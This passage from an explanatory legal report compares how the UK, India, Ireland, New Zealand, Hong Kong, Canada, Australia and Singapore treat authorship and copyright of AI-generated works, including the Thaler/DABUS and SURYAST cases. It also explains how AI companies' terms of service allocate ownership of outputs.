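| The same pictures, if the prompts determined their details | Possibly ordinary copyright for the student | No change |
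| The repainted picture | Ordinary copyright in the student's painting, and probably section 9(3) copyright in the generated image | Copyright in the student's painting only |
| The AI-generated song | Recording copyright, and perhaps section 9(3) copyright in the words and tune | Recording copyright only |

For now, the student has a reasonable argument for stopping a British rival from reprinting the eleven pictures, even if one-line prompts produced them. The student would have to persuade a court that the pictures can be original and that the user, not the company behind the model, made the arrangements for creating them, but would not have to prove ordinary authorship. If a publisher printed the pictures without crediting the student, section 9(3) would not give the student a moral right to object.

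After repeal, the student's position would be close to the one under American law. To claim copyright in the eleven pictures, the student would have to show that the prompts, edits or other choices made the student their author in the ordinary sense. Parliament would also have to decide whether repeal applied only to new works or also ended copyright in existing ones.

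## Which other countries name an author for computer-generated works?

Ireland, New Zealand, Hong Kong, South Africa and India have statutes that name an author for computer-generated works. All but India's use almost the same words as section 9(3) of the UK Act, although some summaries of British policy describe that section as unique to the UK. In the Indian Copyright Office's *Copyright Office Order* (2026), dated 31 August, the Registrar of Copyrights applied India's rule to Stephen Thaler's picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*. He found that the picture was original and that Thaler could be its author, but rejected the application because Thaler insisted on naming his machine as the author.

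### The five statutes

| Country and provision | Author of a computer-generated work | What "computer-generated" means | How long copyright lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland, section 21(f) of the 2000 Act | Whoever undertakes "the arrangements necessary for the creation of the work" | The author "is not an individual" | 70 years after the work is first lawfully made available to the public |
| New Zealand, section 5(2)(a) of the 1994 Act | The same words | There is no human author | 50 years after the work is made |
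| Hong Kong, section 11(3) of the Copyright Ordinance | The same words | There is no human author | 50 years after the work is made |
| South Africa, section 1 of the 1978 Act | Almost the same words, which also cover computer programs | No definition | No separate term |
| India, section 2(d)(vi) of the 1957 Act | "the person who causes the work to be created" | No definition | No separate term |

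The Irish Statute Book's *Copyright and Related Rights Act, 2000* (2000) defines a work as computer-generated only if its author is not an individual. But section 21(f) makes the person who arranged for the work's creation its author, and that person may well be an individual. Read literally, the rule would help only companies, a problem the British definition avoids. An Irish court would probably avoid this result by reading the definition to mean that no individual created the work in the ordinary sense. It would also have to apply *Infopaq*, the European ruling that a work must be its author's own intellectual creation, because Ireland is still in the European Union.

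New Zealand's Act expressly allows the author to be a company. NZLII's *Copyright Act 1994* (1994) notes section 9 of the UK Act as the provision's counterpart. The law firm Bell Gully's *New Zealand’s unusual stance on artificial intelligence and copyright* applies the rule to Thaler's picture and concludes that he would be the author. This seems right on authorship, but a New Zealand court would still have to find the picture original.

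No Irish, New Zealand or South African court is known to have applied these provisions to generative AI. Thaler has not tested them either; according to ThePrint, by April 2026 he had sought copyright only in the United States and India. South Africa granted him a patent, but that doesn't determine who would own the copyright in a picture there. For now, the British video game case, *Nova*, is probably the best guide in countries that share the British wording, though it doesn't bind their courts.

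The Hong Kong government reviewed its rule in a 2024 public consultation on copyright and AI. It proposed to leave section 11(3) unchanged because it considered the wording broad enough, and it kept to that position when it reported to legislators in February 2025. It had also proposed an exception that would let developers copy works to train models, but it abandoned that idea on 23 July 2026 in favour of best-practice guidelines, according to the Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from July 2026* (2026). That decision did not affect section 11(3), which Hong Kong is keeping while Britain proposes to remove the provision it was modelled on.

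The Indian government has not proposed to change its rule. In February 2024, a minister told Parliament that existing law was "well-equipped" to protect AI-generated works and that the government had no plan to create a separate right. In December 2025, a government committee published the first part of a working paper on generative AI. That part covers training and leaves the authorship of outputs for a second part.

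### Thaler's application in India

Thaler applied to the Indian office on 3 May 2022. He named DABUS, short for "Device for the Autonomous Bootstrapping of Unified Sentience", as the author and himself as the owner. His American application for the same picture had named the Creativity Machine as the author instead.

The Office objected in July 2023 that an author had to be a person recognised by law. Thaler replied a month later but still had no decision in April 2026, when the Delhi High Court told the Office to decide within eight weeks. The Registrar, Unnat Pandit, then held three hearings and appointed a senior advocate, Rajeshwari Hariharan, to give independent advice.

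Thaler said that DABUS had worked without a prompt. He had trained its neural networks on photographs he had taken, thesaurus entries and English sentences, and had written short descriptions that linked the photographs to words. The software then varied the networks' internal activity, which produced many possible associations between images and ideas. It reinforced those that passed a certain threshold and converted the result into a picture. Thaler said he had not chosen or foreseen the picture's final form.

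Thaler argued that this made DABUS the "immediate and operative cause" of the picture, and that he was only an indirect cause. Naming him in the register would credit him with a picture that he did not make and perhaps could not have made. Unlike most copyright applicants, he was trying to show that he had contributed little.

### Why the Registrar rejected DABUS

Pandit held that the author under section 2(d)(vi) is the person responsible for the work coming into existence, whatever performed the last step, and that "autonomy in execution is not synonymous with conception of a work". Thaler had designed DABUS, chosen its training method, supplied its material and started the process, so he was the person who caused the picture to be created.

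Thaler also pointed out that the author of a film in India is its producer, which can be a company. He argued that "person" must therefore include non-humans. Pandit agreed that the word should have the same meaning throughout the Act, but said it always means someone or something the law already treats as a person. A company has that status, and so does a Hindu idol for limited purposes. Nothing gives it to software, and Thaler had by then accepted that DABUS did not have it.

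That concession also defeated his claim to ownership. Under section 17 of the Indian Act, the author is normally the first owner, and under section 19 an assignment needs the owner's signature. DABUS could not own the copyright or sign an assignment. Pandit added that owning a computer does not automatically make someone the owner of the copyright in everything it generates.

The decision is a change for the Office, which in 2020 had registered *SURYAST* with an AI system listed as a co-author.

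### The refusal to amend

At the last hearing, on 24 June, the Office offered Thaler the chance to name himself as the author. He declined, but his side proposed naming him if the register also recorded that DABUS had generated the picture. Pandit treated this as a conditional offer and held that he could not rewrite the application himself.

Thaler's lawyer, Abbott (2026), called the rejection "a separate procedural issue" in *Indian Copyright Office makes landmark decision on AI-generated works* and said his side had proposed naming Thaler. Both accounts can be true, but Abbott leaves out the condition, and the Indian Copyright Office notes that Thaler never filed a corrected form. Thaler could probably have obtained the registration by accepting the offer. Pandit left him free to reapply under his own name and to ask separately for a neutral remark about how the picture was made.

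Thaler appealed instead. Thyagarajan reports in *Delhi High Court to examine whether AI can be recognised as author* that on 26 November 2026 the court asked the Registrar to respond and listed the case for March 2027. Abbott had said in September that the appeal would ask the court to recognise Thaler as the author. If the appeal does ask this, the judge may have to decide how much a person must do to "cause" a work, which matters far more to ordinary users than the status of DABUS.

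### One picture, two opposite refusals

American officials refused to register the picture because, by Thaler's own account, it had no human author and so no copyright for him to own. The Indian Registrar refused because Thaler was the author and the form named something else as the author. Thaler could have removed the Indian objection by changing that entry. In the United States, he would also have had to describe something creative that he had contributed.

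The difference arises mainly because India's statute has a rule for computer-generated works and the American one does not. The Registrar also treated originality and authorship as separate questions. Nanda and Subramanian (2026), in *Originality Without Authorship*, approve of this separation and cite a criticism that the American courts let the lack of a human author settle both questions.

The facts differed too. Thaler's lawyer had told American officials almost nothing about what Thaler put into the picture, but in India Thaler described his own photographs, the texts he had selected and the links he had written between them. An American examiner who had known this could at least have asked whether any of the photographs were still visible in the output, as the hand-drawn mask was in *Rose Enigma*.

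### Does the order fit *Eastern Book Company v. Modak*?

The Supreme Court of India set the country's standard of originality in 2007, in *Eastern Book Company v. D.B. Modak*. A publisher of law reports had sued rivals for copying its edited versions of court judgments. The judgments themselves were free to copy. The court held that labour and expense were not enough for copyright in the edited versions, and that the editors had to use skill and judgement with at least a minimal degree of creativity. It protected the editors' decisions about how to divide judgments into numbered paragraphs and how to show which judges had agreed or dissented. It did not protect routine work such as correcting mistakes and filling in citations.

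Pandit began with this standard, writing that a work must come from its author and show more than trivial skill, judgement and creative effort. But he judged Thaler's picture mainly by the result. He found that the picture had a particular arrangement of shapes, colours and tones, that nobody had fixed this arrangement in advance, and that the picture did not copy any known work. He concluded that it was creative enough.

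He also explained that such a work can be original even though nobody intervenes at the final stage, if someone "supplies and curates the relevant inputs, configures and initiates a non-trivial generative process". Pandit described this as reading the originality requirement in harmony with the authorship rule.

This is hard to reconcile with *Modak*, where the law-report editors got copyright in choices they had made and that were visible on the page. Thaler chose photographs and texts, but by his own account he did not choose the arrangement that Pandit found creative. Little therefore connects the creativity in the picture to Thaler, who was treated as its author. Nanda and Subramanian ask whether *Modak*'s idea of discernment and choice can describe random variation inside a neural network, or whether it needs a person's judgement.

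The best defence of the order is that *Modak* concerned human editors, and the court had no reason to consider section 2(d)(vi), which Parliament added in 1994. If originality always required a person to choose the final expression, that section would apply to almost nothing. Hariharan, the independent adviser, made this argument, which British lawyers also use to defend section 9(3). It is a good reason to adjust the standard somewhat, but not necessarily as far as Pandit did, because Parliament may have had in mind programs whose output people had largely planned. A registrar also cannot change a Supreme Court test, so the High Court may well examine this part of the order closely.

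Nanda and Subramanian find a similar gap in the reasoning on authorship. Pandit borrowed from *Aalmuhammed v. Lee*, an American case in which a consultant on the film *Malcolm X* failed to prove that he was one of its authors. The court looked for the "master mind" behind a work, which Pandit took to mean someone with ultimate creative control over the whole. But he then called Thaler the "initiator", and a person can start a process without controlling what it produces, as Thaler said he had done. Pandit partly guarded against this objection by adding that the American phrases were only aids and that the words of the Indian statute were the test.

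### Prompting someone else's model

Most people who generate pictures did not build the model they use, take the photographs it was trained on or decide how it works. Pandit confined his decision to DABUS and said that the degree of human involvement varies between systems. Patel (2026) observes in *India opens copyright door to AI works, rejects AI authors* that this leaves open how much involvement is enough.

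Some of the reasoning in Pandit helps a person who only types prompts. Pandit held that owning or developing a system does not by itself make someone the author of every output, because there must be a link to the particular work. When a customer asks a commercial model for a picture of a fox, the customer has that link and the company behind the model does not, because the customer requested that picture and nobody else started the process that made it.

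Other parts of the order weaken the customer's position. Pandit wrote that the author must have had enough "creative control" over the particular work, and been closely enough involved in arranging it, for the law to treat them as its cause. He relied on a long list of things Thaler had done. Someone who types one line into ChatGPT has done only the last, which was to start the process.

Pandit wrote that a work made by curating inputs can be original, which leaves open whether works made in other ways can be too. The Copyright Alliance's *Top Noteworthy Copyright Stories from August 2026* (2026) nonetheless presents the passage as the standard for originality. A user who uploads reference photographs, adjusts the settings and plans a series of images is fairly close to Pandit's description. Someone who types a single short prompt is not close to it, and under the present order probably could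 not count on being the author.

A court might still hesitate to exclude that user. If neither the user nor the developer caused the picture to be created, it has no author, even though Parliament passed the rule to supply one. Judges could read the Indian wording broadly enough to include the user, since "causes" is an ordinary word that does not obviously require creative control. They would then have to decide whether a picture to which a person contributed so little can be original under *Modak*.

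### The picture book in India

The student who wrote the story by hand is its author in India, as elsewhere. As the artist, the student is also the author of the new painting on the twelfth picture.

Whether the student is the author of the eleven untouched pictures depends on how the student made them. A student who photographed foxes and rivers, captioned the photographs, trained a small model on them and used it to generate the illustrations would probably be the author under the order. This would be close to what Thaler did. If the student typed eleven short prompts into a commercial service, the student would have a better claim than the company that runs it, but the claim might still fail. Detailed prompts, reference images and a record of rejected versions would all strengthen it.

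If the claim succeeded, the student's copyright would last longer than in Britain. India's Act has no shorter term for computer-generated works, so the usual term of the author's life plus sixty years would apply. If the student died in 2086, copyright in the pictures would last until the end of 2146, seventy years longer than under the British rule.

If the student registers the book, the form should name the student, not the model, as the author of the pictures. Any request to mention the model should be separate from that claim.

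## How do Canada, Australia and Singapore decide without such a rule?

Canada, Australia and Singapore have no provision that names an author for a computer-generated work, so a court would have to apply ordinary copyright law to an AI-generated picture and ask whether a person put enough of the right kind of effort into it. The leading cases predate generative AI and concern law reports, television schedules, telephone directories and horse-racing tables. They suggest that a picture made with little human direction has no author in any of the three countries, and so no copyright. No court in these countries seems to have ruled on generative AI yet, but a Canadian case about an AI-generated sunset is pending.

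### Skill and judgment in Canada

The Supreme Court of Canada set the country's standard of originality in *CCH Canadian v. Law Society of Upper Canada* (2004). Legal publishers had sued the regulator of Ontario's lawyers because its library photocopied their material. According to the central passage of the judgment, quoted by the copyright lawyer Howard Knopf (2026) on his blog *Excess Copyright*, an original work must originate from an author, must not be a copy of another work, and must result from the author's skill and judgment. This skill and judgment must amount to more than "a purely mechanical exercise".

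The publishers' headnotes, the short summaries printed above a judgment, met this standard. Their edited versions of the judgments did not, because correcting spelling and adding details such as the lawyers' names took too little skill.

The court also held that a work doesn't have to be creative, so Canada could protect careful but uncreative work that the United States would not. But a person still has to apply skill and judgment to the expression and not just to the idea, which limits how much this helps AI users.

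### A sunset in the style of Van Gogh

In 2020, Ankit Sahni, an intellectual property lawyer in New Delhi, photographed a sunset with his phone. He gave RAGHAV, an AI program created by Raghav Gupta, the photograph, a copy of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night* and a number that set how strongly to apply the painting's style. RAGHAV uses neural style transfer, in which a neural network renders the content of one image, such as the outline of a building, with the textures and brushstrokes of another. Sahni called the result *SURYAST*, from the Hindi word for sunset.

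Sahni then tried to register the image in several countries, describing the applications on LinkedIn as "legal test cases". CIPPIC's *Notice of Application* (2024) sets out the results. India registered it in November 2020 with RAGHAV as a co-author and issued a withdrawal notice a year later, but the entry stayed on the register. Canada registered it on 1 December 2021, listing Sahni and RAGHAV as authors at the same address. The United States issued its final refusal on 11 December 2023.

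Canada was one of the first countries to register an AI as a co-author, as several law firms reported, but the registration meant very little because no Canadian official had considered whether an AI can be an author. Knopf points out that he could register a roll of toilet paper with Donald Trump's picture on it for $63. The Canadian Intellectual Property Office does not examine applications or accept copies of works, and its website issues certificates instantly.

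In court, a certificate creates a presumption that copyright exists and belongs to the registered owner, so a challenger has to produce evidence to the contrary. Knopf thinks producing it is usually easy, and cites a 2021 ruling that certificates may not be strong evidence.

### CIPPIC's challenge

The Canadian Internet Policy and Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC), a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, asked the Federal Court in July 2024 to strike out the registration (file T-1717-24). It wants the court to declare that *SURYAST* has no copyright, while Sahni wants the court to declare that he and RAGHAV are co-authors. Failing that, both sides want the court to declare that Sahni is the only author.

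CIPPIC's *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Applicant*, filed in June 2025, argues that only a human can be an author. It quotes the Federal Court of Appeal's statement in *PS Knight* that expression "invariably is the product of a human mind". The remark helps CIPPIC but is not decisive, because that case concerned an electrical code that people had written. CIPPIC also relies on provisions of the Copyright Act that refer to an author's citizenship and death, much as the American court did in *Thaler*.

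Sahni's lawyers, Deeth Williams Wall, responded in July 2025 in their *Memorandum of Fact and Law of the Respondent*. They point out that the Act never says an author must be an individual, and that it recognises the "maker" of a film, which can be a company. The comparison is weak because the Act treats "maker" and "author" as separate terms, and because a company is a legal person and RAGHAV is not.

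Deeth Williams Wall also argue that if using AI prevented copyright, Parliament would have to say so, and they note that Britain, Ireland and New Zealand have legislated on the authorship of computer-generated works. But those countries passed their rules to supply an author for works that had no human author, which if anything suggests that such works have no author in a country without a rule.

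Sahni said in an affidavit that RAGHAV's contribution was "distinct, disparate and independent" from his. Canadian law, like British law, treats people as joint authors only if their contributions are not distinct. By Sahni's account, then, RAGHAV would not qualify as a joint author even if it were a person.

### What Sahni contributed

The harder question is whether Sahni himself is the author. CIPPIC argues that he supplied only the idea of combining a particular photograph and painting at a chosen intensity. It adds that RAGHAV determined the brushstrokes, colours and textures, and that Gupta admitted users may be unable to control what the program generates.

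Sahni's lawyers reply that a photograph is expression, not an idea. Sahni had framed his so that the sky filled the upper two thirds, and he says he chose *The Starry Night* for its patterns and because it also shows a sky and buildings. The lawyers have a good point about the photograph, because if *SURYAST* keeps the photograph's composition, some of its expression came from Sahni. CIPPIC's argument about brushstrokes does not cover that expression.

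Sahni already owns the copyright in the photograph, however, and could rely on it against anyone who copied the composition through *SURYAST*, without needing a second copyright in the whole output. A Canadian court could take the approach American officials took to *Rose Enigma* and recognise his rights only in the parts of his own work that remain visible.

CIPPIC also argues that his choices were too trivial to meet the *CCH* standard. *The Starry Night* is one of the most popular paintings for style transfer and a common example in tutorials. The painting's popularity is weak evidence of triviality, since *CCH* does not require creativity and a person can choose a popular painting for good reasons.

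A better argument comes from the Supreme Court's definition of judgment, which includes comparing options while producing a work. CIPPIC contrasts Sahni with the designer in *Lainco* (2017), who developed a building's structure through long trial and error. Sahni says he considered how the painting's style would merge with his photograph when he set the number, but his lawyers do not say that he generated several versions and chose among them.

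They argue, as Jason Allen did in Colorado, that chance does not prevent copyright. They cite Jackson Pollock's paintings, tie-dyed shirts and tables of numbers from a random number generator. The last example is doubtful because software produces the whole table, and the Australian cases show that a court may well find that it has no author.

### Is CIPPIC an "interested person"?

The Federal Court may never decide these questions, because CIPPIC may not be entitled to bring the case. Section 57(4) of the Act lets the court correct the register at the request of the Registrar or "any interested person", and CIPPIC does not own, use or want to copy *SURYAST*.

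CIPPIC argues that the phrase is broad, because Parliament chose it in 1993 to replace the narrower "any person aggrieved". It also says that nobody else has a reason to challenge the registration, so the error will remain unless a public-interest group can bring a case. Sahni takes no position on standing, but he objects that CIPPIC did not make the Registrar a party and says the court should defer to the Registrar's decision. Knopf finds this argument bizarre, since all that happened was that a computer accepted a fee.

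Knopf nonetheless thinks CIPPIC lacks standing. He says that earlier cases under the section involved owners, licensees or people in a dispute over rights, and that being interested in a legal issue is not enough. He also cites *York University v. Access Copyright*, a 2021 Supreme Court decision in which the judges declined to give guidance without a "live dispute". The objection is serious because a court can raise it even if neither party does. If the judge accepts it, the case could end with the registration intact and no ruling on AI.

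The music industry wants a ruling that covers more than this one picture. In June 2026, the court allowed Music Publishers Canada (2026) to intervene, and the group filed its submissions on 15 July. It agrees with CIPPIC that only humans can be authors, but asks the court to judge AI-assisted works case by case, according to the person's skill and judgment. Its announcement says that Sahni developed the AI tool, but the court papers name Gupta as RAGHAV's creator. CIPPIC said in April that the parties were waiting for a hearing date, and no hearing or judgment appears to have followed by early December 2026.

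The Canadian government has not set such a rule. Its 50-page AI strategy does not contain the word "copyright", although the minister for AI had promised to address the subject, according to Global News' *Canada's AI strategy doesn't mention copyright. Ottawa says 'stay tuned'* (2026). In *AI-generated content and intellectual property protection in Canada* (Wilbur, 2026), lawyers warned that people who rely too heavily on AI for code or creative work risk losing protection.

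### Australia's telephone directories

Australian courts have come closer to the problem by refusing copyright to material that software largely produced. They rely on *IceTV v Nine Network*, a 2009 decision of Australia's highest court, the High Court. The broadcaster Nine accused IceTV, which published an electronic television guide, of copying programme times and titles from its schedules. The judges held that IceTV had not copied a substantial part of the schedules, and stressed that copyright protects what an author creates through "independent intellectual effort", not the labour or expense of collecting information.

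Nine's copyright in its schedules was not in dispute, so the court did not need to say what a work needs to have copyright. Lower courts have nevertheless followed its remarks on this. Sookman (2010), in *Is there copyright in a directory produced by a computer*, observes that they brought Australia closer to *CCH* in Canada and *Feist* in the United States.

The phone company Telstra lost its claim to the White Pages and Yellow Pages the next year. The Federal Court of Australia's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd* (2010) describes how a computer system called Genesis produced the directories. People typed in about 15 per cent of the listings, and the rest entered the database automatically. The software then:

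- checked each listing against written rules on fonts, spacing and forbidden words
- carried over last year's entries to start the new edition
- sorted the listings, for example by filing "$" as "dollar"
- laid out draft pages, which employees checked and edited with the help of a program that scored each page out of 100 for following the rules

Telstra filed 91 affidavits about this work, but the trial judge, Michelle Gordon, found that nobody had contributed enough to be an author. Much of the human effort came before the directories existed in any material form, and much of the rest was not intellectual effort of the right kind.

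On appeal, Telstra argued that a work is original if nobody copied it, so a court need not identify an author. Someone claiming copyright in a new AI-generated picture might argue something similar. Chief Justice Patrick Keane rejected Telstra's argument, holding that copyright in a literary work "can subsist only if it originates from an individual". Hearsay's *Telstra Corporation Limited v Phone Directories Company Pty Ltd* reports his finding that the Genesis computer system and its predecessors, not individuals, had overwhelmingly compiled the directories.

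The court left open the possibility of copyright in some works people make with software. *Directories Case* (2010) quotes a passage in which Justice Nye Perram accepted that a program's user can be the author if they are "directing or fashioning the material form of the work". He contrasted such a user with one who does not control the form of what the program produces, and compared the second situation to a plane flying on autopilot.

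### Code that nobody wrote

*Acohs v Ucorp* (2012) is probably a closer precedent for generative AI. Acohs ran a system that produced safety data sheets for chemicals. Employees entered information about a chemical, and when a customer asked for a sheet, the system assembled it and generated the HTML, the code a browser uses to display a page. Acohs claimed copyright in that code.

The Federal Court rejected the claim, and the appeal judges agreed. The programmers had written the system but not the code for any particular sheet. The people who entered the chemical data had not written any HTML. Acohs could not treat the two groups as joint authors either, because they had not collaborated on the code.

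The developers and users of a language model are in much the same position. The developer builds the software but does not write the user's story, and a user who types "write me a story about a fox" does not write the story's sentences. They have not collaborated on the story either, because the developer probably does not know it exists.

Unlike Acohs's employees, who were not trying to shape any HTML, an AI user may ask for specific expression and then reject or change what the model produces. A novelist who has a model rewrite a paragraph twenty times, changing the instructions after reading each version, could plausibly claim to be "directing or fashioning" it. But Gordon's point about timing would weaken a claim based on prompts alone, because a person writes the prompt before the output exists, so editing the text afterwards is safer evidence of authorship.

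The Australian government has no settled policy on the copyright status of AI outputs. In October 2025, when it ruled out a copyright exception for training AI models, it asked its Copyright and AI Reference Group to consider whether to clarify or update how the law applies to AI-generated material. No amendment appears to have followed, so the directory and data-sheet cases remain the best guide.

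### Singapore's racing magazines

Singapore modelled its 1987 Copyright Act on Australia's, and its courts have reached similar conclusions. In the Singapore Court of Appeal's *Asia Pacific Publishing Pte Ltd v Pioneers & Leaders (Publishers) Pte Ltd* (2011), the publisher of the magazine *Punters' Way* accused the publisher of a rival, *Racing Guide*, of copying the way it presented horse-racing information. For about a year, both magazines had printed the same four kinds of table in the same order: the horses in each race, tips and results, training records and past performances. Both got the racing data from the Singapore Turf Club.

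The trial judge found for *Punters' Way* and held that its publisher, a company, could be the author of the tables. The Court of Appeal disagreed. Lai (2012), who represented the winning side, explains that an author must be a human being, not a company. A company can still own copyright, such as in its employees' work, but it has to trace the work to a human author. This requirement is stricter than the American rule on works made for hire.

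The judges also noted that courts had granted copyright in timetables and street directories compiled by hand, and that software could now do the same work at "the touch of a computer key or two". They suggested that courts might one day have to reconsider those decisions, and accepted that a highly automated work may have no identifiable human author and therefore no copyright.

The Singapore Court of Appeal refined the test in *Global Yellow Pages Limited v Promedia Directories Pte Ltd* (2017), another directory case. It said a work must be "causally connected with the engagement of the human intellect" (quoted in *Intellectual Property Law*). A compilation that barely qualifies gets "thin" protection, so a rival infringes only by copying nearly all of it.

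### Singapore's 2026 consultation

*Public Consultation on Artificial Intelligence and Singapore's Intellectual Property Regime*, published by Singapore's Ministry of Law on 26 August 2026, applies these cases to generative AI. According to the consultation, a court would look at whether a person's decisions show enough intellectual effort and are sufficiently reflected in the final work. Effort spent on other things, such as checking facts or entering data, generally does not count.

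The ministry then lists evidence that might support a user's claim to copyright. Before generating anything, a user might choose a model for its distinctive style, write detailed prompts or adjust settings such as the seed. Afterwards, the user might compare many outputs, combine several into a comic, or redraw and rewrite parts by hand. The ministry notes that major jurisdictions are most willing to recognise this last kind of contribution.

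The list is more favorable to prompts than the U.S. Copyright Office's approach, since it includes their detail, number and purpose as possible evidence of control. It also includes whether the user or the AI system wrote the final prompt, which could matter to people whose image service rewrites their prompts.

Lawyers and industry representatives at earlier meetings had favoured a sliding scale, with stronger protection for works that had more human contribution. Works that barely qualified would get the thin protection described in *Global Yellow Pages*, and other people could borrow freely from the parts that came mainly from the AI. Some participants thought this would preserve an advantage for artists who work without AI.

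Singapore's government has not adopted either the list or the sliding scale. It asked the public what kinds of human contribution should count, whether the answer should differ for AI agents that carry out many steps themselves, and whether courts, legislation or non-binding guidance should supply the criteria. The Ministry of Law extended the deadline for replies from 22 October to 5 November 2026 and does not seem to have announced a decision since.

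### The picture book in three countries

In all three countries, the student owns the copyright in the handwritten story and in the new painting on the twelfth picture. The eleven untouched pictures would be hard to protect if the student typed one short prompt for each and accepted the first result.

A Canadian court would look for skill and judgment in the pictures' expression and would probably find little. The student could still register all twelve pictures online without anyone asking how they were made. A rival who reprinted the eleven would then have to disprove the copyright, perhaps by obtaining the student's prompts. If the student had compared many versions and skilfully corrected details, the claim would be stronger, and the student would not have to prove the corrections were creative.

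An Australian court would ask whether the student shaped each picture or only started the model. A student who moved the fox, replaced the oak and changed the light through separate instructions could argue that they directed the picture's form. The court's precedents concern text, so it would have to adapt them to pictures.

The student may also find it harder in Australia to claim copyright in the selection and order of the illustrations. Australia's Act limits compilations to those "expressed in words, figures or symbols", which fits a telephone directory better than a set of pictures. Canada's Act expressly covers a selection or arrangement of artistic works, and the Singaporean Act that the Court of Appeal applied in 2011 covered compilations "in any form".

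In Singapore, the student should keep the prompts, settings and rejected versions as evidence of their choices. If those choices were barely enough for copyright, the student could probably stop a rival from reprinting the pictures unchanged, but not from drawing a similar fox beside a similar river.

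## Do the AI company's terms decide who owns the output?

An AI company's terms of service settle who owns the output only between the company and its user, and they don't bind a rival who never agreed to them. They can give the user whatever copyright the company has, but they can't create copyright in a picture that the law leaves unprotected. The terms therefore make almost no difference to the student's eleven untouched pictures in the United States. They may matter more in Britain, where the company behind the model has at least an arguable claim to be the pictures' author.

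### What five companies' terms provide

The table compares OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), Google's *Terms of Service* (2026) and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) with the terms of Suno, which generates songs from text prompts. Suno outlined its new rules in *An update to our downloads policy and Terms of Service* (2026). Other details come from ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, and from a summary in Terms.Law's *Suno AI Music Rights*.

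| Company and effective date | Who owns the output | What the company may do with it | Free and paid users | Limits on the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | The user, who also receives any right OpenAI has | Run and improve its services, and train models unless the user opts out | No difference | No passing output off as human work, and no using it to build competing models |
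| Anthropic, 8 October 2025 | The user receives any right Anthropic has | Much the same, but the opt-out does not cover feedback or material flagged for safety review | No difference | No using the service to build competing products or models |
| Google, 30 July 2026 (US version) | Google "won't claim ownership" | Host, copy and modify the user's content to run, improve and develop services | No difference | No passing output off as human work, and no using it to develop AI models |
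| Midjourney, 27 May 2026 | The user, "to the fullest extent possible" | Copy, adapt, display, distribute and sublicense it permanently | Companies with revenue above $1 million a year, and their employees, need a Pro or Mega plan to own it | No misleading people about its nature or source |
| Suno, 3 September 2026 | Pro and Premier subscribers receive Suno's rights | Run, promote and improve its products, including AI models | Free users get personal use only; paying users may exploit songs they download | No commercial use of remixes |

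Google's promise is weaker than an assignment. If a court found that Google owned the copyright in a picture, the user could hold Google to its promise, but Google would still own the copyright, and the user could not normally sue a rival for infringing it. Anthropic assigns its rights, but only "subject to your compliance" with its terms, so a user who broke them might not receive any rights.

Midjourney's revenue rule is oddly broad because it covers "any employee" of a company above the threshold. Read literally, this includes a supermarket cashier who makes pictures at home on the cheapest plan. The terms don't specify another owner for the cashier's pictures. Midjourney also makes pictures public by default and lets other users remix them, so a student who used it without the "stealth" feature has given strangers permission to adapt the fox pictures.

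Suno has given different answers about who owns the songs its users generate. Its help page *Who owns an extension?* said that Suno owned free users' songs and that subscribers owned theirs. After settling a lawsuit with Warner Music in November 2025, Suno told paying users that they "generally are not considered the owner" because Suno had generated the output, according to Music In Africa's *Suno adjusts AI music ownership terms after Warner Music partnership*. Yet Suno's help page *Who owns my songs after I cancel my subscription?* tells subscribers that they "remain the owner". A court would probably give the terms more weight than the help pages.

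Suno and its rival Udio can also control their users' songs without owning the copyright, by restricting downloads. A Suno Pro subscriber can download 20 songs a month and a Premier subscriber 60, and the limits apply even to songs made before September 2026, according to Suno's *Upcoming Changes FAQ*. Udio stopped downloads after an agreement with Universal Music, according to heise online's *AI Music*.

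### Why "if any" matters

In March 2023, OpenAI's terms assigned to users "all its right, title and interest in and to Output" (OpenAI, 2023). By 2026, OpenAI had added "if any" after "interest". A user reading the old wording might have thought that OpenAI owned the output and was transferring it to them. The new wording makes clear that OpenAI doesn't promise it has anything to transfer. It works like a quitclaim deed, in which someone gives up whatever interest they have in a piece of land without stating that they have one.

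The two extra words probably changed little legally, because the old clause also transferred only OpenAI's own rights. But they make it harder for a user to argue that OpenAI promised them a copyright. Anthropic also disclaims any warranty of title. Suno assigns its interest in "any Output owned by Suno", which has much the same effect. Terms.Law notes that Suno does not warrant that copyright will exist in a song.

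The assignment's effect depends on which country's law applies. If an American user types one line and accepts the picture, nobody is the author, so the company has no copyright to assign. In Britain, a user who made the arrangements necessary for the picture owns any copyright from the start and doesn't need the assignment. If a British court decides that the company made those arrangements, the assignment transfers any copyright to the user.

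Britain protects AI-generated recordings, so if Suno is a recording's producer, it has rights to assign. *They Didn't Own the Music Used to Create the Platform*, from the British composers' trade body PCAM, therefore goes too far in dismissing Suno's assignment as "legally meaningless in practice" because copyright law does not recognise AI-generated works. That claim is largely right about the United States.

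In both countries, the assignment also needs the company's signature. In *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network* (2013), a US appeals court accepted that people could transfer their copyright by clicking to agree to online terms. An AI company that assigns its rights, by contrast, has only published its terms on a web page, though a court would be unlikely to let it deny them.

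### People who never agreed to the terms

An owner can enforce copyright against anyone, but can enforce a contract only against someone who agreed to it. The leading American example is *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996). Zeidenberg bought a CD-ROM of telephone listings under a licence that barred commercial use, then sold access to the listings online. The federal appeals court in Chicago enforced the licence even though it assumed that the listings had no copyright. Judge Frank Easterbrook added that "strangers may do as they please", because contracts generally affect only their parties.

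A free Suno user who sells a song may therefore break a contract even if nobody owns the song. Someone who hears the same song on the radio and copies it hasn't agreed to Suno's terms. But not all American courts follow *ProCD*. In *ML Genius v. Google* (2022), the federal appeals court in New York held that copyright law overrode a lyrics website's contractual ban on copying its transcriptions. That objection is stronger against a company's ban on copying or selling outputs than against its ban on lying about who made them.

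The terms also give users little protection against each other. Midjourney forbids users from reposting other people's creations without permission. If another user reposted the student's foxes, Midjourney could ban that person, but the student could not sue for the breach because the terms give no benefits to third parties. To stop the reposting in court, the student would need copyright in the pictures.

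### When two users get the same fox

OpenAI warns that output "may not be unique", and any rights it assigns to one user don't cover other users' output. All users of a model share the same weights, so two people who ask for a fox beside a river may get similar images even from different starting noise. With the same prompt, settings and seed, the images may be nearly identical.

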